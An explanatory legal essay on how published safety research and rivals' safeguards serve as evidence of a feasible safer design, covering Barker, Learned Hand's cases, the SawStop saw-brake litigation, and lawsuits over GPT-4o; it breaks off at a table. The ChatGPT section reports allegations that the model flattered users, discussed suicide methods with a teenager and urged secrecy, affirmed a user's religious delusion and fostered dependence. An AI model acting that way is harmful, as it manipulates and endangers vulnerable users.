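# Published AI safety research as evidence that a safer design was feasible

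## How negligence and design-defect law ask whether a safer design existed

In American law, a person injured by a product can usually sue its maker for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or under product liability, which covers defects in the product itself. These include design defects, which are flaws in the plan that every unit shares. On either ground, much of the trial tends to concern whether the maker could have used a safer design at acceptable cost. People who say that an AI system harmed them have begun to bring such suits, and the companies they are suing have published a good deal about how their systems go wrong. These publications include safety papers, which study a harmful behaviour or a method for reducing it, and system cards, which report tests and known risks and usually accompany a new model. Along with the safeguards that rival companies already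 use, they are possible evidence that a safer design was feasible. How much this evidence proves depends on what a plaintiff has to show, which courts worked out in cases about much older machines.

*Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned a high-lift loader, something like a very tall forklift. In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the loader's regular driver at a building site in Santa Cruz, after only limited instruction. The ground sloped sharply in several directions. As Barker raised a load of lumber towards the second storey, co-workers thought they saw it tip and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him.

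Barker's main expert told the jury that the loader's base was too narrow and that it should have had outriggers, arms that reach out from the sides and brace a machine against the ground. Cranes had them, and so did some high-lift loaders. With a seat belt and a roll bar, Barker argued, he could have stayed in the cab. The maker's experts had an answer to each proposal. Outriggers were unnecessary on suitable ground, and no competing loader of similar height carried them, though one rival offered them as an option on a taller model. A roll bar was pointless because so bulky a machine would not roll right over. Seat belts would have made matters worse, by slowing the driver's escape. The jury had to decide whether Lull should have built a different loader, and by ten votes to two it found for the defendants. (The Supreme Court threw the verdict out, because the trial judge had misdescribed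 the test for a defect.)

### Negligence and the price of a precaution

A plaintiff who sues in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm, each as more likely true than not. Duty is seldom the hard part. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and that a company owes it to anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Harm usually means bodily injury or damage to property. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is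 not too remote or unforeseeable. Under *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), a standard instruction from the state's Judicial Council, California jurors decide whether the negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm.

Safer designs are relevant to breach, which means that the defendant's conduct fell below reasonable care. Under the companion instruction, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), jurors balance what the maker "knew or should have known" about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it.

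The best-known version of that balance comes from a dispute over a sunken barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which Judge Learned Hand decided for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, and so should bear part of the loss. The answer, he wrote, depended on the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is a breach when

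B < P × L.

In an invented example based on Barker's loader, outriggers add $300 to the cost of each machine. Over the machine's working life, they cut the chance of a serious tipping accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and such an accident costs $1 million. Because outriggers remove only part of the risk, P is the reduction in probability, 0.0008, and P × L is $800. A careful maker would spend $300 to avoid an expected loss of $800, so leaving the outriggers off is a breach. If setting the arms down before every lift also wastes $600 worth of time over the machine's life, B rises to $900, which exceeds the expected loss avoided, and a careful maker could leave the outriggers off.

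Hand put no numbers on the *Anna C* case, and jurors do not normally calculate anything. He also counted more than money as a burden, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

Fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had considered the defence that hardly anyone else in the trade took the precaution either. In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, ran into a gale, and each lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. Other tugs had received the weather forecast by radio and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. These two had only the masters' own radio sets, which were out of order. Reliable sets were cheap, but only one line of coastal carriers supplied them to its tugs. Hand accepted that in most cases "reasonable prudence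 is in fact common prudence", but he did not treat custom as decisive, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He also found no custom in this case, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and he was willing to hold that the owners who had thought them necessary were right.

The radio was already on sale and in use on other tugs, so the case is better authority for pointing to a rival's working safeguard than for pointing to a method that exists only in a paper. Industry custom still counts as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A company whose safety practices lag behind its rivals' is therefore in a worse position than one that matches them, though matching them doesn't guarantee that it will avoid liability.

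The law is less clear on how closely a careful company has to follow research. The New Jersey Courts' model jury charge *Design Defect* (1999) quotes a ruling that holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in the field, who "should keep abreast of scientific advances". Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially where it is not well established in practice. These views are compatible, since a company may have to know of a paper without having to build what it describes. But Choi also suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree. If courts did so, *The T.J. Hooper* would lose most of its force in AI cases, and a safeguard that no company had adopted would be very weak evidence.

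### Four ways to judge a design

In a design-defect claim, the jury, at least in theory, judges the product and not its maker's conduct. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is disputed. Jurors in some states consider what consumers expect, while those in others apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits in light of possible alternatives. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of case law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It binds a court only if that court adopts it. Texas has a statute on design defects.

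| Test | What the plaintiff must prove | Must there be a safer alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use | No |
| Risk-utility, as in *Barker* | The design caused the injury; the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks | No, but jurors weigh whether there was one |
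| Restatement (Third), section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and its omission left the product "not reasonably safe" | Yes |
| Texas statute | There was a safer alternative design, and the defect was a producing cause of the injury | Yes, feasible when the product left the maker's control |

The consumer expectations test suits products that fail to do what they are made to do. The New Jersey Courts give the example of a bicycle whose brakes do not hold when a rider would expect them to, and they reserve the test for rare and obvious cases. California's version, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), also covers foreseeable misuse. Nevada's version, according to a court opinion in the CALI casebook chapter *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, is based on an ordinary user with "the ordinary knowledge available in the community".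 Safety research adds little under this test because ordinary users do not read it. The test's weakness is that a consumer often has "no idea how safe the product could be made", as the Supreme Court of California acknowledged by quoting the scholar John Wade.

That is why *Barker* gave plaintiffs a choice between consumer expectations and risk-utility. California jurors now receive the risk-utility version as instruction No. 1204, which Ramakrishnan reproduces in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The instruction lists the gravity and likelihood of the harm, "[t]he feasibility of an alternative safer design at the time of manufacture", the alternative's cost, and its disadvantages. Because these factors are separate, an alternative may be feasible and cheap and still be rejected for its disadvantages, as the seat belts might have been.

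*Barker* also moved the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to persuade the jury that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court reasoned that evidence on feasibility and cost involves "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This fits AI companies rather well, since outsiders seldom know how they trained a model or what they tried and rejected. Under *Barker*, a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable if the jury concludes in hindsight that the design was unsafe.

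Section 2(b) puts the burden on the plaintiff. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted it, recalled in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they wanted to express the Hand formula in plain words. They left out the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. Under the rule, a consumer's disappointed expectations are relevant but cannot make a design defective on their own. The drafters also wanted to stop juries from condemning whole product categories, so a plaintiff has to propose a safer version of the same product. Whisky without alcohol does not qualify, because it lacks what buyers want.

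Twerski and Henderson counted twenty-five states whose opinions rather clearly support section 2(b), and argued that nearly all the others require an alternative design in practice, whatever their opinions say. Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in 1997, but they found no reported Connecticut case in which a plaintiff had reached the jury without an alternative design, except where the product simply malfunctioned. They were defending a rule they had helped write. Clune (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that jurors are able to weigh expert evidence under the consumer test, and that the Restatement removes what made product liability distinct from negligence. Still, it would be rash to go to trial over a complicated product without an alternative design.

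The Texas Legislature defined the requirement in the most detail. A "safer alternative design" is one that, in reasonable probability, would have prevented the claimant's injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control, by applying "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge" (as reproduced by FindLaw). The phrase "reasonably achievable" could help a plaintiff who relies on research, because it seems to cover designs that nobody had yet built but that a competent team could have. A Texas appeals court held in *Honda of America Manufacturing, Inc. v. Norman* that proving the statutory elements is necessary but "not alone sufficient" to win the case.

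### Five questions about any alternative

Whichever test applies, lawyers end up arguing over much the same points about the alternative, and Barker's jury heard evidence on most of them:

1. Was it known in time?
2. Would it have worked in this product?
3. What would it have cost, in money and in usefulness?
4. Would it have created new dangers?
5. Would it have prevented this injury?

Publications are strongest as evidence of when a method was known. If a paper came out before the product did, the maker will struggle to argue that an expert in the field could not have known of the method. Later papers are much weaker evidence because, as Twerski and Henderson report, most American courts do not hold sellers to information that was unavailable at the time of sale. The relevant date is somewhat less clear for AI, because a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps updating it, and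 a plaintiff could argue that each update was a new chance to adopt what researchers had found by then.

It is harder to show from a paper that the method would have worked in the defendant's product. Lull's expert raised this objection to the outriggers, saying they would have turned the loader into a crane, a different machine for different ground. A defendant could raise a similar objection if researchers tried a method only on a small experimental model, but would have much less basis for it if the company itself had studied the same model that the plaintiff used.

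A paper can supply part of the evidence on cost. Researchers may report that a method slows a model down or makes it refuse harmless requests, but they are unlikely to know how much a delayed launch or lost customers would have cost the company. Those figures are in the company's internal files, which a plaintiff can reach through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. In California, the company also has its own reason to produce them, because it has to justify the design.

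Under New Jersey's jury charge, a design that makes the product more dangerous overall is not a reasonable alternative, and it is "of no moment" that it would have avoided the injury in the particular case. The Supreme Court of California gave the example of a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but created a greater risk in other, more common crashes. A publication helps the plaintiff on this point only if the researchers looked for side effects across the range of ordinary use. If they measured only the harm they hoped to reduce, the maker can fairly reply that nobody knows what else would have changed.

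A publication alone cannot establish that the alternative design would have prevented a particular plaintiff's injury, because studies measure average effects. If a method removes 70 per cent of a model's dangerous replies, the reply that the plaintiff received might have been among the other 30 per cent. The Texas standard is slightly easier to meet, since a design that significantly reduces the risk can qualify as safer, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually direct evidence of causation, because the master of one tug testified that he would certainly have put in to shelter if he had received a forecast like the one he missed. A plaintiff injured by an AI system will more often have to rely on chat logs and an expert's opinion.

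Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused the accident. More generally, courts tend to be somewhat more lenient on causation when the evidence of breach is strong. A publication that clearly shows what the company should have done may therefore help a plaintiff indirectly on causation, even though it cannot prove causation itself.

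### Faulty design and faulty process

Some complaints against an AI developer concern testing rather than design. A model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, is a design choice, so if the prompt told the model to please its users, a plaintiff can propose a different prompt. But much of a model's behaviour comes from training, an automated process of trial and error whose results, in Ramakrishnan's account, developers discover more than they design. If the prompt was faultless but the model had a harmful tendency that proper testing would have revealed, the complaint is that the company released the model without checking it well enough. Ramakrishnan argues that asking jurors about "an alternative design" in such a case is confusing, whereas the negligence instruction directs them to consider what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

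Monitoring raises the same difficulty. A developer might have software flag suspicious use and employees review the flags. How much human review reasonable care requires depends on how good the software is, and vice versa. Jurors in a negligence case can judge the whole arrangement, while a design claim covers only the software. Releasing a model can also be careless, for instance if a company gives a dangerous model with no effective safeguards to a plainly unfit customer. Product liability applies only to products that have been sold or otherwise distributed. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers prompt an unreleased model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Product liability would not apply because the company had not distributed a product, but a negligence claim would be available.

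Catherine Sharkey, a prominent advocate of product liability for AI, has answered that developers' choices about training data and testing can support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but replies that jurors thinking about a finished product will sometimes misjudge how much those choices matter.

Claims about process have their own weakness in causation. The notes to *CACI No. 1221* quote a California ruling that a failure to test "cannot, standing alone, cause any injury". They also quote another that the maker of a dangerous article is negligent if it omits reasonable tests that would have revealed the defect. The rulings are compatible because testing prevents injury only if the company acts on the results. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the company would have held the model back or released it with better safeguards. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is so hard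 to show for opaque AI systems that he would drop the requirement of negligence altogether. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the rules of proof, as they have for other plaintiffs. Either way, a plaintiff who says that testing would have led to a safeguard must be ready to answer the five questions about that safeguard.

If a design-defect claim fails, a negligence claim based on the same design may fail too. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors could not find the Blazer's design free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently. A plaintiff who wants a separate negligence claim has to base it on how the defendant tested, monitored or released the product. The most useful publications for that purpose are papers describing tests that other developers were already running, and system cards listing the tests the defendant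 ran before release.

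## SawStop: a rival's table-saw brake as evidence against the industry

The tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* lacked a device that was cheap, on sale and already in use on similar boats. People injured by table saws have had a harder case. They have relied on SawStop, which stops the blade when it touches skin. SawStop worked, but no major manufacturer had adopted it, and nobody sold it in the kind of light, cheap saw that injured them. Someone who sues an AI company based on a research paper would be in much the same position.

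### The brake and the licensing talks

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. The SawStop system puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a human body absorbs some of it, so the signal drops when a finger touches the blade. The drop triggers a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds, and the blade retracts below the table. When the system works, the operator gets a small nick.

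Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the system in 1999 and began contacting manufacturers that year, according to the Eastern District of Virginia's decision in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc.* (2016). His company, SawStop, showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and then opened talks with Ryobi, Black & Decker and others. Most of the public account of those talks comes from SawStop. The Fourth Circuit appeals court set out that account in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc.* (2015), at a stage of the case when the judges had to assume that the company's allegations were true.

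According to that account, SawStop asked for a royalty of about 8 per cent of wholesale prices. The manufacturers were impressed, and several ran their own technical studies, with good results. A Black & Decker employee told Gass that a licence was "inevitable". In January 2002 Ryobi agreed to a royalty that would start at 3 per cent and could rise to between 5 and 8 per cent. SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity in the agreement. Ryobi's lawyer promised to do so, but Ryobi then stopped replying. Black & Decker offered 1 per cent and wanted SawStop to take on liability for various risks. By June 2002 the talks had collapsed. SawStop started making its own saws and began selling them in 2004.

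The manufacturers had ordinary commercial reasons to hesitate. Nobody had tried the brake in the marketplace, and SawStop itself estimated that fitting it to every table saw could take until 2008. The brake did not prevent kickback, in which the blade catches the wood and throws it at the operator. At least one person in the industry thought that users who trusted the brake would stop using other safety features. The manufacturers also worried that if some of them adopted the brake, anyone hurt on another company's saw could sue and argue that the saw was unsafe without one.

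### *Osorio v. One World Technologies*

Carlos Osorio worked for a contractor who installed hardwood floors. Early in 2005 the contractor paid $179 at Home Depot for a Ryobi benchtop saw, a small, often portable type. On 19 April Osorio was cutting a piece of wood lengthwise when his left hand slipped into the blade. He wasn't using the blade guard, and he had taken off the rip fence, which guides the wood. According to the Sun Journal, his lawyer learned of SawStop from a CNN video while researching the case.

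Gass was the main witness at the February 2010 trial described in the First Circuit's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). He testified that he had presented the system to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw. Osorio also offered expert evidence that a benchtop saw with the brake would still be portable. The jury heard that Ryobi was developing flesh-detection technology with its competitors.

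Ryobi's lawyers replied that the saw would be bigger, heavier and much more expensive. Under cross-examination, Gass agreed that the system could trigger when nobody had touched the blade, particularly when cutting wet or pressure-treated wood. Contractors' saws often get wet and take rough treatment. The two sides also disagreed about whether such a small saw could absorb the force of stopping its blade that quickly, and Osorio's lawyers had no prototype to settle the point.

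The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, about six times what he had sought, according to the Sun Journal. It also found him 35 per cent at fault, which would have reduced the award to $975,000 on the negligence claim alone. But the jury also found a breach of the implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use, Massachusetts's equivalent of strict product liability, and his share of the fault did not reduce the damages on that claim.

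Osorio could answer some of the five questions about an alternative design better than others. He could easily show that Ryobi had known of the brake in time, since Gass had presented it about five years before the contractor bought the saw. He also had a strong case that the brake would have prevented this injury, because it responds to contact and the reason a hand slipped hardly matters.

His evidence on cost was weaker. An extra $150 would have raised the price of a $179 saw by 84 per cent, and the estimate came from a man who hoped to sell the technology. False triggers seem more like a nuisance than a new danger, although a contractor who had to keep replacing parts might consider them more serious. The largest gap was in the evidence that the brake would have worked in this saw, since the jury had only the experts' opinions on that point.

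Ryobi asked the trial judge, Nathaniel Gorton of the District of Massachusetts, to overturn the verdict, partly because of the missing prototype. Gorton refused in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc. et al.*, noting that the jury had heard "hours of testimony" on the cost and feasibility of putting the brake in a benchtop saw. Ryobi appealed, arguing that a plaintiff must present an alternative that takes account of the product's weight, cost and other particular features.

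The First Circuit held that Massachusetts law does not require a plaintiff to prove that the alternative design passes a cost-benefit test. The state's highest court had adopted the factors listed in *Barker*, and jurors may weigh them as they see fit. A manufacturer that thinks its design was reasonable should produce evidence of that. The judges cited an earlier Massachusetts case in which the plaintiff won a case over a dangerous snowmobile without suggesting any alternative. They also rejected an argument from the Product Liability Advisory Council, which supported Ryobi, that the easiest way to prove feasibility is to point to a product already on the market.

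Ryobi also argued that Osorio was in effect attacking a whole category of product, the cheap portable saw. It cited a case in which another appeals court had refused to hold the Volkswagen microbus, a van, to the crash standards of an ordinary car. The First Circuit answered that a claim attacks a whole category when the plaintiff offers no alternative design, but these parties had spent much of the trial arguing about one.

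That answer does not fully address Ryobi's complaint, which was that a heavier saw costing nearly $330 is a different product from a light one costing $179. But a jury could reasonably decide that a heavier, more expensive portable saw is still a portable saw, and an appeals court does not retry the facts.

The decision left other juries free to disagree, and one did. In another suit over a Ryobi saw without the brake, the jury found for Ryobi. The Seventh Circuit threw out that verdict in *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies, Inc.* (2013) because the trial judge had let Ryobi's lawyer argue that the plaintiff's lawyers had brought the case as part of a joint venture with Gass, the inventor. Gass's interest in these cases was still a reasonable concern. Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) raised the question of whether an inventor can create a market for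 a product by testifying as an expert. The question mattered because about 60 injury suits over this kind of technology were pending in March 2010, according to the trade publication Woodworking Network. But when no established manufacturer has built the safer product, the inventor may be the only person who can say much about what it would cost.

### When the inventor would not testify

Daniel Dixon bought a similar Ryobi saw in Louisiana in September 2009 for about $150, and it injured him in January 2011. He proposed the same brake as an alternative design. In *Dixon v. Home Depot U.S.A., Inc., et al.* (2015), Judge Robert James of the Western District of Louisiana dismissed that part of his case before trial.

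Louisiana's statute requires an alternative design that existed when the product left the manufacturer's control. Courts there accept a design that somebody had "at least conceived" by then, so a published paper might well meet this requirement. The plaintiff must also show that the risk of harm outweighed the burden of switching to the alternative, including the added cost of manufacture and any loss of usefulness. For a complicated product, the plaintiff needs detailed expert evidence to show this.

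Dixon had almost no evidence that the court could use. Gass refused to testify, and had not signed his general declaration about the technology under penalty of perjury. Dixon offered Gass's testimony from earlier trials, but it rested on reports that the judge had never seen. The other expert, Robert Holt, was an experienced mechanical engineer who had also testified for Osorio. He had tested saws that already had the brake, but he had not tested whether it would fit a saw like Dixon's, and his views on its economics came from other people's reports.

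James wrote that the earlier testimony would not have been enough even if it had been admissible. It contained too little about the cost of redesigning and manufacturing the saw, and nothing about the effect on sales or what buyers would lose if the saw became bigger, heavier and harder to carry. Some of this was Gass's testimony from the *Osorio* trial, so evidence that had helped to win $1.5 million in Massachusetts would not have reached a jury in Louisiana. Louisiana's stricter statute explains part of the difference, but Dixon also lacked a witness who had fitted the brake to a comparable saw, or had at least worked out in detail how to do it and what the result would cost and weigh.

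Dixon's second alternative design did survive. It was a better guard with a riving knife, a crescent of metal directly behind the blade that makes kickback less likely. The knife costs less than a dollar to make, and Holt estimated the guard's cost at $10. The defendants did not deny that these parts had existed in 2009 or that the risk outweighed the small burden of adding them. SawStop would have protected Dixon against more kinds of accident, but the guard with a riving knife was much easier to prove as an alternative design.

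A New York plaintiff, Cleant Hilaire, lost for a similar reason in *Hilaire v. DeWalt Industrial Tool Co.* (E.D.N.Y. 2014). His expert proposed several alternatives, including SawStop, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. The expert had never designed a table saw. He admitted that he had never seen one on the market with the safety devices he described, although SawStop's saws had by then been on sale for a decade. The judge excluded his testimony and ended the case.

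### The alleged agreement not to adopt

In February 2014 SawStop sued a large part of the table-saw industry under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It alleged that the manufacturers met in October 2001, during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would, then chose none. According to SawStop, their motive was to limit product liability, because they could all keep telling juries that the brake was not viable as long as no major manufacturer used it. SawStop also accused them of manipulating the safety standards of Underwriters Laboratories, a private standards body that had rejected SawStop's proposal to require the brake on every table saw.

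The trial court dismissed the whole suit, and in 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived part of it. At that stage the judges had to decide only whether the alleged facts, if true, made an agreement plausible. The court let the boycott claim proceed against some of the manufacturers because SawStop had described a particular meeting, named at least six people who took part, and alleged a vote and a shared motive. The fact that every manufacturer ended up without a licence would not have been enough alone, since competitors often make the same choice independently. The court upheld the dismissal of the claims about safety standards because SawStop had described only ordinary participation in setting them. The majority said it was not endorsing the merits of the case. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting in part, thought the companies had negotiated too differently from one another to suggest a common plan.

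The claim failed because SawStop sued too late. Antitrust plaintiffs have four years to sue, and the talks had collapsed in 2002. SawStop argued that the manufacturers had hidden their agreement until a former Ryobi engineer, David Peot, testified about it at the *Osorio* trial in 2010. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) and held that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 at the latest. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were "colluding", and in 2006 a law firm had warned SawStop that it might be running out of time to sue. No court decided whether the manufacturers had agreed to keep the brake off the market.

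The evidence that emerged is ambiguous. The manufacturers held a vote at the 2001 meeting and agreed to pool their test data and develop their own finger-sensing system. A public notice announced the joint venture in December 2003. SawStop called it a smokescreen and alleged that it produced nothing. The trial judge who first dismissed the antitrust suit thought Peot's testimony, read in context, showed only that some manufacturers had started this joint venture. But Peot also agreed that companies without the brake could have been in "real legal trouble" if a major manufacturer had adopted it.

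In February 2001, Daniel Lanier, a Black & Decker representative, gave a talk to the Defense Research Institute, an association of defence lawyers, about how plaintiffs might get evidence of SawStop into product liability trials and how defence lawyers might keep it out. David Fanning, SawStop's vice-president, was in the audience. He took the message to be that if no manufacturer adopted such a brake, the industry could use that fact to argue that the brake was not viable. Fanning was not a neutral witness, but the reasoning he described makes sense whether or not anyone agreed to act on it.

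### One adopter, or none

Suppose that two large manufacturers share a market and that a brake would cost each of them $10 million a year. If neither adopts it, each pays $5 million a year in injury claims. If only one does, the other's claims rise to $20 million, because plaintiffs can now point to a rival's working product. A manufacturer that fits the brake still pays $1 million in claims. These figures are invented, but they give each manufacturer the following yearly costs:

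| | Rival has no brake | Rival fits the brake |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer has no brake** | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Manufacturer fits the brake** | $11 million | $11 million |

Each manufacturer's costs are lower if it matches its rival, whether or not the rival fits the brake. The market can therefore settle with both manufacturers using the brake or with neither, and each saves $6 million if neither does. The table omits the cost to people who lose fingers and receive no compensation.

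The two companies can both leave the brake off without conspiring. Each can watch the other and wait, which antitrust law permits, because it punishes agreements and cannot do much about companies that reach the same conclusion separately. Customers can do more to change this by buying saws with the brake. If being the only one to fit the brake would bring in more than $6 million in extra profit, one manufacturer will do it, and the other will then have good reason to follow.

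SawStop's own saws did not create that kind of pressure, because they made up less than 1 per cent of American table-saw sales. The Fourth Circuit observed that the big manufacturers could still describe the brake as a fringe technology. Adoption by Ryobi or Black & Decker would have been much harder to dismiss, and it would have produced the evidence that Dixon lacked. A benchtop saw sold with the brake in ordinary shops would have had a known price and weight, and its manufacturer would have had records of sales and false triggers. When no large company adopts a safety device, plaintiffs have neither these figures nor a major manufacturer's example to cite.

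Courts can weaken the incentive by refusing to treat an industry's inaction as proof that nothing better was feasible, as Learned Hand did in the tugboat case and the First Circuit did in *Osorio*. A government can go further by requiring every manufacturer to act at the same time, so none gains by waiting for the others.

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) spent fourteen years considering such a rule for table saws. It began in October 2011 and formally proposed the rule in May 2017. In the proposed test, a probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. Manufacturers could have met that limit with any design they chose.

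The commission issued a revised proposal in November 2023. *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, objected that the analysis of the rule's effects on them was still deficient. In August 2025 the commission announced that it would drop the proposal, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported. The CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, which covered several abandoned rules, criticized regulations that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. The commission formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September (CPSC, 2025) and would have to issue a new one to revive the rule.

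## The ChatGPT lawsuits: OpenAI's own safety publications as evidence

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over ChatGPT can quote the company itself, whereas Osorio and Dixon had to rely on an inventor to show that a safer saw was possible. During 2025 OpenAI published research on users who turn to ChatGPT for emotional support, an account of an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, a description of how its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. Most of this is better evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk than that it had a safer design available. Some of it was published too late to prove even that OpenAI knew of the risk at the time of the injury.

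### Three injuries and one model

The suits discussed here concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept updating. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months, discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing for design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for wrongful death, among other claims.

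Of the ChatGPT lawsuits, *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) uses OpenAI's publications in the most detail. Michael Lines, who is 34 and has bipolar disorder, came to believe in early 2025 that he was Jesus Christ. He alleges that GPT-4o treated this belief as a possible divine calling and later wrote to him in the voice of Jesus. He attempted suicide in late March, apparently on the 28th, and spent almost two weeks in hospital. He claims design defect and failure to warn, and also argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence.

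Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. Her mother alleges in *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that GPT-4o encouraged Carrier to rely on it, turned her against her partner and agreed with her when she rejected crisis lines.

Lines and Carrier's mother allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google by a day, which left one week for safety tests. GPT-4, an earlier model, had more than six months. This allegation could support a negligence claim about how OpenAI released the model, although the plaintiffs would still have to show what longer testing would have changed.

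San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve ChatGPT suits, including *Raine*, from four California counties. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it argued that the cases involved the same product "(and even version)" and would require discovery of terabytes of data. The claim about versions is doubtful because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times while the users in these cases were using it.

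By 1 December 2026, the group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Other courts have related cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June. As of early December, there were no reports of a trial date or of a ruling on whether the coordinated claims could go to a jury.

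### Product or service?

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims fail. The plaintiffs would lose both the consumer expectations test and *Barker*'s rule that the maker must justify its design, but they could still sue for negligence.

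The best-known ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, but Judge Anne Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. She let much of the case go ahead and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

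That reasoning helps Lines more when he objects to GPT-4o's memory or human-like manner than when his real objection is to the words ChatGPT produced. *Garcia* also doesn't bind California courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Judges in California have disagreed about treating social media as a product. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each challenged feature was a product.

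Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prohibits anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by saying that GPT-4o acted on its own. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it can argue that nobody knew how to make a model behave better.

That last argument has some force. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of rival developer Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But to propose an alternative design, a plaintiff only has to show that a different instruction, filter or version would have produced safer replies, not explain the model's inner workings.

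### What each publication proves

Much depends on whether a publication came before or after the injury.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
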